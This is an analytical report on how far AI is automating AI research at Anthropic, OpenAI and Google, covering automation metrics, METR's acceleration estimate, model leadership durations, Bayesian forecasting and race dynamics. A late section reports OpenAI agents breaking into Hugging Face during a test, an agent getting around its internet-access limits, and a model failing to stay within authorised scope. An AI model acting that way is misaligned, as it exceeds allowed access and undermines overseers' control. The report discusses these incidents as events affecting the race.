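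Anthropic's second figure comes from its R&D Automation Index, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes. Anthropic used Slack messages and other work records to rate its work on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share of work rated AL4 was below 1% in February 2026.

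The headline figure depends heavily on the level chosen. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, which includes work that AI does under close human direction, and none was at AL5. Anthropic could therefore have reported more than 90%, 26% or 0% from the same records. It also used its own models to rate the work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is a risk.

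OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as an AI system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a success rate, so outsiders can't check whether a system meets it. OpenAI aims to have a full "automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

The 3.1 workdays measure running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours on a successful one. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

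Comparable figures from Meta, SpaceXAI and most Chinese developers are hard to find.

### Why the figures can't be ranked

Google's 75% and Anthropic's 80% are shares of different things. Suppose AI writes 900 lines of code at a company and people write 200. The company merges 500 of the AI's lines and 180 of the people's. AI has then written 82% of the new code but only 74% of the merged code. Two companies that use AI in the same way could therefore report different percentages.

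The companies' figures also cover different kinds of code. Google's presumably includes code for Search, Android and other products that have little to do with building better AI, while most of Anthropic's software exists to train, run or sell Claude. But even in Anthropic's figure, a line of code for a billing page counts as much as a line that improves training.

OpenAI and Anthropic have taken a step towards a common standard by both drawing on Epoch AI's work, though they use different parts of it. Anthropic uses Epoch AI's scale of how independently AI works. OpenAI uses Epoch AI's list of the phases of AI research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results, and counts how much text its agents produce in each phase. Readers could compare the two companies more directly if both published both measures, though each company would still be rating itself.

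Each company also decides what to publish and when. Anthropic released its code figures and its index in the months before its share sale, when it had an interest in looking advanced. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, saw "some marketing" in Anthropic's framing, along with "a lot of very sincere beliefs", according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Silence is just as hard to interpret, because a developer that publishes nothing may have little to report or may not want rivals to know how well its methods work.

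### More code doesn't mean proportionally more progress

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because counting lines measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

Another reason is that writing code is only part of the work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, people at Anthropic can no longer review code as fast as Claude writes it, so review now holds up the rest. The company describes this as an example of Amdahl's law. If a share p of a project's time becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then:

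speed-up of the whole project = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with four spent writing code, four waiting for experiments and two on review and decisions. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, the coding takes half a week and the whole project takes 6.5 weeks, which is only about 1.5 times as fast. If the extra code also adds a week of review, the speed-up falls to about 1.3 times. Even if the coding took no time, the project would take six weeks.

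OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active researcher reached a record in August 2026, but notes that its computing power had also grown a lot since 2025, so agents don't account for all of the increase. It expects overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest.

In a study that MIT Sloan summarised in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. Shipping software is different from training a better model, but a developer that wrote twice as much code could still easily see its research speed up by much less.

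### Fixed goals and open questions

AI does best at research when somebody else has set the goal. Every time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster without failing the correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

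Claude has also done well on the more open-ended problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap that a method closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents designed all their own experiments and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

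Without such a score, agents have done worse. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected the results in both cases. Two cases are a small sample, and researchers may be harsh judges of work on questions they have already studied. Even so, the result fits OpenAI's definition of an intern, which covers only well-defined tasks.

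AI models seem to be weak at choosing what to try next, but improving. Anthropic found 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked several models what they would have done instead. A Claude model that could see how each session ended then judged whether the person's choice or the model's was better. It preferred the choices of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time. Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly, so the rise between the two models is more informative than either percentage, and neither percentage shows that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

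OpenAI's agents also still depend on people. Very little of their output is high-level planning. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed someone to intervene at least once.

### Time horizons no longer separate the top models

For several years, the most widely used independent measure of such abilities was the time horizon published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. According to Anthropic's summary, Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes on software tasks in March 2024. A model released a year later reached about an hour and a half, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year after that.

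METR then began to run out of hard tasks. It estimated that Mythos Preview's horizon was "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. Suppose a test contains only five tasks that would take a person longer than 16 hours. If one model solves four of them and another solves all five, the difference may be luck, yet it could make the second model's estimated horizon several times longer. Such estimates would rank the top models mostly by chance, but they can still show that a model is well behind the leaders.

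### An outside check on Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published the most detailed outside check so far on a developer's AI research. METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They mainly wanted to find out how much faster Anthropic's models were improving than before.

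METR's central estimate was that Anthropic progressed 1.9 times as fast as it had before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The estimate used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests.

Anthropic's own estimates had been lower:

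| Source of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August 2026 | "Not yet" 2 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | At least 1.5 times, but no sustained doubling |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| METR, November 2026 | 1.9 times |

A system card is the technical report a developer publishes with a model. The figure of 1.5 comes from thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

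The August report shows how much wording can matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with a private one that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

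AI's share of the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace rose to 1.9 times its old level, 80% of the increase is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times.

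That is much less than Anthropic's employees reported. In informal Slack polls, people using the company's best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to the whole company. The two figures could both be right, because by Amdahl's law, a 12-fold speed-up of slightly less than half of all the work would make the whole only 1.7 times as fast.

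Lorica reports that METR's estimate also varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the test scores. The index mostly covers tasks with clear answers. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

Progress can also speed up without a research loop. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Reasoning models appeared in 2024, during METR's comparison period, so they probably don't explain the more recent acceleration at Anthropic. But another new method might explain it, and competitors could copy that method.

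Readers can't check most of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but wrote that "it’s hard to say exactly how much". He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

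METR is fairly independent of the companies it studies. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it free use of their models. METR's staff disagreed among themselves about some of the evidence on Anthropic.

The biggest limitation of the 1.9 figure for a ranking is that it compares Anthropic only with its own past. If Google and OpenAI have sped up just as much, Anthropic has not gained on them. When METR added other developers' models to the calculation, the acceleration fell to 1.4. Anthropic may have sped up more than the rest, but METR had seen Anthropic's unreleased models and probably not its competitors'. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent study of Google or OpenAI.

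### How much a claim should change a ranking

Bayes' rule gives the new probability that a developer will be first after it makes a claim:

P(first | claim) = P(claim | first) × P(first) / [P(claim | first) × P(first) + P(claim | not first) × (1 − P(first))]

P(first) is the probability before the claim. P(claim | first) is the chance that the developer would make the claim if it is going to be first, and P(claim | not first) is the chance that it would make the claim anyway. Suppose a developer starts at 25%. A developer that is going to be first would publish an impressive automation figure with probability 0.9, and one that isn't would do so with probability 0.6. The new probability is:

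0.9 × 0.25 / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.75) = 0.225 / 0.675 = 33%

The claim adds only 8 points because even a developer that is not going to be first would be quite likely to make it. The next table uses invented numbers to show how the result changes with the probability that a developer would make the claim if it were going to be first, and the probability that it would do so if it were not.

| | Chance of seeing this if the developer will be first | Chance if it won't | 25% becomes |
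|---|---|---|---|
| A claim that any large developer would make | 90% | 90% | 25% |
| The claim in the example | 90% | 60% | 33% |
| A result from outside examiners that few developers could achieve | 60% | 20% | 50% |
| A claim that a leader would rather keep secret | 40% | 60% | 18% |

The evidence in the third row moves the forecast three times as far as the evidence in the second, even though a developer that will be first is less likely to produce it. This is because the size of the change depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities. The last row is plausible because McCandlish's reasons for cutting METR's report would also be reasons for a leading developer to publish nothing.

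Several claims from one company shouldn't each count in full. In the example, one claim multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises the probability from 25% to 33%. Three independent claims of that strength would raise it to 53%. But Anthropic's code share, its index and its staff polls all partly reflect its employees' heavy use of Claude. If the second and third claims add nothing new, the probability should stay at 33%.

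Claims by competitors also offset each other. Suppose four developers each have a 25% chance of being first. A and B publish figures like the one in the example, while C and D never do, regardless of their position. A and B then rise to 30% each, and C and D fall to 20% each. If all four published equally convincing figures, no developer's chance would change.

A probability should be adjusted for a claim only if it was set before the claim became public. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave Anthropic a 26.4% chance of building the first AGI. They may already have known how much of Anthropic's code Claude was writing, so adjusting their forecast for that figure could count it twice. They could not have known about METR's assessment, which came out in November.

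That assessment could change the order without being very strong evidence. In June, Alphabet led with 33.1%, and Anthropic had 26.4%. Anthropic would overtake Alphabet if METR's findings were more than 1.25 times (33.1 ÷ 26.4) as likely in a world where Anthropic builds the first AGI as in one where it doesn't. If those probabilities were 70% and 55%, Anthropic would rise to 31.3% and Alphabet would fall to 30.9%. If they were 60% and 55%, Alphabet would stay ahead, by 32.3% to 28.1%.

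It is hard to say which pair is closer to the truth, because that depends on how likely METR would be to find the same acceleration at a company that won't be first. A similar study of Google or OpenAI would help. If it found that Google had sped up just as much, Alphabet would get the same adjustment as Anthropic and would lead again.

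## Would a developer that leads now stay ahead?

Since early 2024, few models have ranked first for more than three months, though some companies have held first place for longer by replacing their own top model with a newer one. Rivals have usually caught up within about three and a half months. If AI soon does most AI research, however, the leading company might gain a permanent lead.

### How long leads have lasted

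Epoch AI used its Capabilities Index, which covers more than 50 tests, to identify the best model on each day since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Another 16 models had taken the top spot by June 2026. After GPT-4's lead, the median lead lasted about seven weeks, and none reached 100 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times. But OpenAI often overtook itself, so the lead passed between companies less often. Epoch AI's scores and release dates give this sequence from September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models:

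| Leading company | Models | Period | Days in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | 12 September 2024 to 25 March 2025 | 194 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March to 16 April 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 16 April to 18 November 2025 | 216 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November to 11 December 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro and its successors | 11 December 2025 to at least 9 June 2026 | 180 or more |

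OpenAI led on about 93% of these days. The company that led on a given day was also leading 180 days later about 80% of the time. The index looks like a good guide to who will lead six months later mostly because one company led almost throughout. On Arena, Anthropic led month after month during part of the same period.

Some of these leads were also tiny, because Epoch AI counts any increase as a new record. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released models that beat the previous record, and OpenAI's scored 0.3 points higher than Anthropic's. Scores can also shift when Epoch AI adds new results, even for models whose results have not changed. ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160. In the data published with Epoch AI's article, GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 161.3 to 161.0. So whether OpenAI lost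 the lead in June depends on which version of the index is used.

OpenAI led Anthropic overall in September, but the two were tied by November. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives September overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Fable led on software engineering by 167 to 164, which may matter more if the next advances come from AI that writes research code.

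First place on the Artificial Analysis index changed faster. In September, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were tied for first. On 28 October, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon and said that it ranked first with a score of 59, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) shows that by 17 November, less than three weeks later, Carbon was third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and the new GPT-6.2 Astra.

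Scores on that index can't be compared across these months because Artificial Analysis was revising its tests. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 53 points in September and about 57 in November.

### Why a lead might grow

AI 2027 describes how a lead could grow once AI does the research. Its fictional leading company, OpenBrain, automates coding in early 2027. Its writers imagined OpenBrain's American rivals three to nine months behind. The argument has four steps:

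1. OpenBrain builds an AI that codes better than any person, which makes its research 4 times as fast as it would be without AI.
2. Faster research produces a better AI sooner. Once the AI is also better than any human researcher, the multiplier is 25.
3. That AI helps to build the next one, and the multiplier eventually reaches 2,000.
4. A rival a few months behind is still working at a lower multiplier, so it falls further behind in ability every month.

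Suppose a rival is always three months behind the leader. If research ran at five times today's pace, those three months would contain as much progress as 15 months do now. Epoch AI finds that its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap would grow from 3.5 points at today's pace to 17.5. That is slightly more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, which came out 13 months apart.

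However, the rival in this example is still only three months behind. If its research speeds up in the same way once its AI is good enough, it reaches each level of ability three months after the leader, even as the research loop widens the gap in ability between them.

A three-month lead could become much more secure if research speeds up, because luck would have less time to change the order. Suppose Developer A's expected date for transformative AI is three months before Developer B's, and each date follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one year. If the two dates are independent, A has a 57% chance of being first. If faster research cuts the standard deviation to about ten weeks but the lead stays at three months, A's chance rises to 81%.

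Faster research wouldn't shorten some delays. A court order or a damaged power line could take as long to resolve as it does now, and a two-month stoppage would use up most of a three-month lead no matter how fast research was moving.

The leader might also increase its lead, measured in time. It could spend its extra revenue on chips, or keep its best model to itself so that nobody else could learn from it. A rival that later reached the same ability would then have fewer chips than the leader had at that stage, and would take longer to make the next advance.

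### How rivals catch up

A simple model shows when a gap grows or shrinks. Let D be the gap in ability between two developers. Ability grows at a yearly rate g because of the research loop, and the follower closes the gap at a yearly rate k by learning from the leader. Then:

dD/dt = (g − k)D

To illustrate with invented numbers, if g is 0.7 and k is 1.2, the gap shrinks by 39% in a year. If g rises to 2 and k stays the same, the gap more than doubles in a year. The disagreement about growing leads is largely about whether g will exceed k. Faster research doesn't guarantee that, because a follower with good AI researchers of its own could also copy faster, raising k.

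Methods have spread quickly between developers so far. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, and a Google reasoning model was at the top of Epoch AI's index 194 days later. Rivals can learn a method from a published paper, but even just knowing that something works saves them months of trying alternatives. Researchers who change employers also bring knowledge of failed experiments, which companies rarely publish.

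Developers can also train their own models on the answers of a rival's model, which is called distillation. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that a White House adviser accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of distilling its Kimi K3 from Claude Fable 5, a claim that some experts doubted. In the scenario *AI 2027*, China instead steals OpenBrain's best model and ends up only a few months behind.

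Models that anyone can download give a rough idea of how far followers trail. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them have been an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, behind the best closed models. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take almost seven months, so a follower's gap can look larger in points than in months. The true lag may be longer still, because there is some evidence that developers of downloadable models tune them more heavily for tests.

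Distillation works only if outsiders can use the leader's model. A company that stopped releasing its best systems would make k smaller just as its own research was speeding up. Staff could still leave, and spies could still steal the model.

The supply of chips for experiments also limits the leader's growth rate. In addition, a better training method doesn't speed up the research loop until the company has trained a new model with it, and a large training run can take months.

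### What would show that leads are growing?

One good test of whether leads are getting longer is how long rivals take to match each new record. The next table applies this test to seven of OpenAI's records, using the scores published with Epoch AI's article.

| OpenAI's model | Released | First rival to match it | Days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus | 352 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98 |
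| o3 | April 2025 | Grok 4 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (0.3 points short) | 47 |

The table shows no sign of growing leads. Three different companies caught up with OpenAI, and the two shortest delays are among the last three. But the table covers only released models, and the research loop was probably weak for most of this period, so these delays can't rule out a change in 2027.

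A second test is whether the best scores start to rise faster. A steady rise of 14 points a year gives little support to the idea that the loop was already compounding. Naam (2026), in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, is also sceptical, and reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

The trend may have steepened since September. Globaia, a little-known site that charts Epoch AI's data, lists a record score of 174. If that score is comparable with GPT-6 Astra's 166, the best models gained 8 points in about three months, more than twice the usual pace. A single jump could easily be noise or the result of a revision to the index.

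For the leader to pull away, its scores would also have to rise faster than its rivals' for several releases in a row.

A change could appear in companies' research output before it appears in test scores. Epoch AI examined the code behind Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and found that the share of working days on which contributors merged very-high-effort code rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. This measure is more informative than a count of lines because it tracks work that would be hard for people to do in a day, but it covers only one product at one company. The same measurement at Anthropic and Google would show whether OpenAI was speeding up more than they were.

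OpenAI seems to think the loop is getting stronger. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra is the company's first public model with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. The rating describes how much the model could help, not a measured gain over rivals.

### Models and events that rankings leave out

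Public rankings can put developers in the wrong order when some hold models back longer than others. Suppose Developer A finishes a model in January and releases it in May, while Developer B finishes an equally good one in March and releases it in April. B leads the rankings in April even though A finished its model two months earlier.

Rankings can already miss a developer's strongest model. FutureSearch, in a forecast of whether OpenAI's next big model could lead most rankings for at least four weeks, notes that competitors keep stronger models for internal research. In April 2026, OpenAI was first on Epoch AI's index while Anthropic was measuring the research abilities of its Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's data includes an early version of Mythos Preview without a score, which requires at least four test results, so the index can't show which company had the better model that month.

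*AI 2027* predicts that this gap will matter more once AI does the research, because a few months of secrecy would then hide a huge difference in ability.

Safety problems can also interrupt a leading developer's training. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI then stopped part of its reinforcement learning, training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

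OpenAI stopped work again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that, after an agent got around limits on its internet access, the company paused other training of its most capable models and any testing or use of them that involved tools. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

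These pauses lasted about as long as many models stay on top, so a similar pause could determine which developer is first in a close race. They don't seem to have done lasting damage to OpenAI's ranking. GPT-6.2 Astra was second on the Artificial Analysis index in mid-November, seven weeks after the report about GPT-6.1.

Governments can also force a developer to withdraw its leading model. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 on US orders three days after its release, according to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The model topped one version of Epoch AI's index while customers had no access to it. Anthropic's staff could presumably keep using it, so a similar order against internal use would slow research much more.

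It is hard to tell how forecasters reacted to these events, because there appear to be no readings of the first-AGI questions from just before and just after any of them, and the latest Metaculus figures for individual developers date from June. Leaderboard prices help only a little more. OpenAI's price for topping Arena fell from 14.5% four days before it announced its first pause to under 1% in mid-October. But those prices come from two contracts with different deadlines, and OpenAI was already far behind on Arena in August, so the pauses may have had little to do with the drop.

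A forecaster who simulates arrival dates can include pauses by adding a random, partly shared delay to each one.

### Could rankings make developers less careful?

A developer that believes a rival is close behind may skip safety work to stay ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies this with a mathematical model.

Each team in the model has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. Here e measures enmity, and when it is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster.

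Suppose there are two teams, e is 1, and both know that A's capability is 0.2 higher than B's. If A chose a safety level of 0.5, B could win by choosing 0.29, and it would do so because any chance of a safe win is better than losing. A can prevent this by lowering its own safety level to 0.2, since B would then lose even with no safety. A wins, but with an 80% chance of disaster. The danger is greatest when the teams are close in capability, and if A's advantage were 0.9, the chance of disaster would be only 10%.

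The paper's most surprising result is that information tends to make the race more dangerous. The table gives the average chance of disaster, calculated from the model, for two teams when e is 1. Capability ranges from 0 to 2 in the first case and from 0 to 1 in the second, where cutting safety makes more difference to who wins.

| What each team knows | Capability from 0 to 2 | Capability from 0 to 1 |
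|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about its position has less reason to take risks. A team that knows its own capability is low cuts safety to compensate, and a stronger team has to take that into account. More teams and more enmity between them also raise the risk.

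An accurate public ranking would move developers from the second row towards the third. This would raise the danger by 9 points in one case and not at all in the other, so the model gives only a weak reason to keep rankings secret. Developers can also test each other's released AI systems, so they would already know much of what a ranking would show. A leak about an unreleased system might affect them more.

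The model also leaves out a lot. Each team chooses its safety level once and can't change it after an accident. Safety always slows a team down in the model, though a company whose agents attack other people's computers may lose more time than it saved by taking less care. The teams also can't make agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026 even though they had close competitors, which the simplest version of the model would not predict. But both had just had security incidents, and neither stopped all of its research.

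Other critics object to describing AI development as a race at all. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) argues that race rhetoric is risky even if nobody is racing, because it encourages haste and makes cooperation harder. Forecasts can have this effect too. In *AI 2027*, China is only a few months behind the fictional company OpenBrain, so OpenBrain's leaders feel pressure to continue despite signs that their AI is working against them. Executives who expect that situation might start hurrying years before it exists, and their rivals might hurry in response.

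Information about rivals can also make a race safer if it helps developers cooperate. If two developers agree to pause, each needs to know that the other has stopped. A public leaderboard can't show that, but outside evaluators with access to both companies might.
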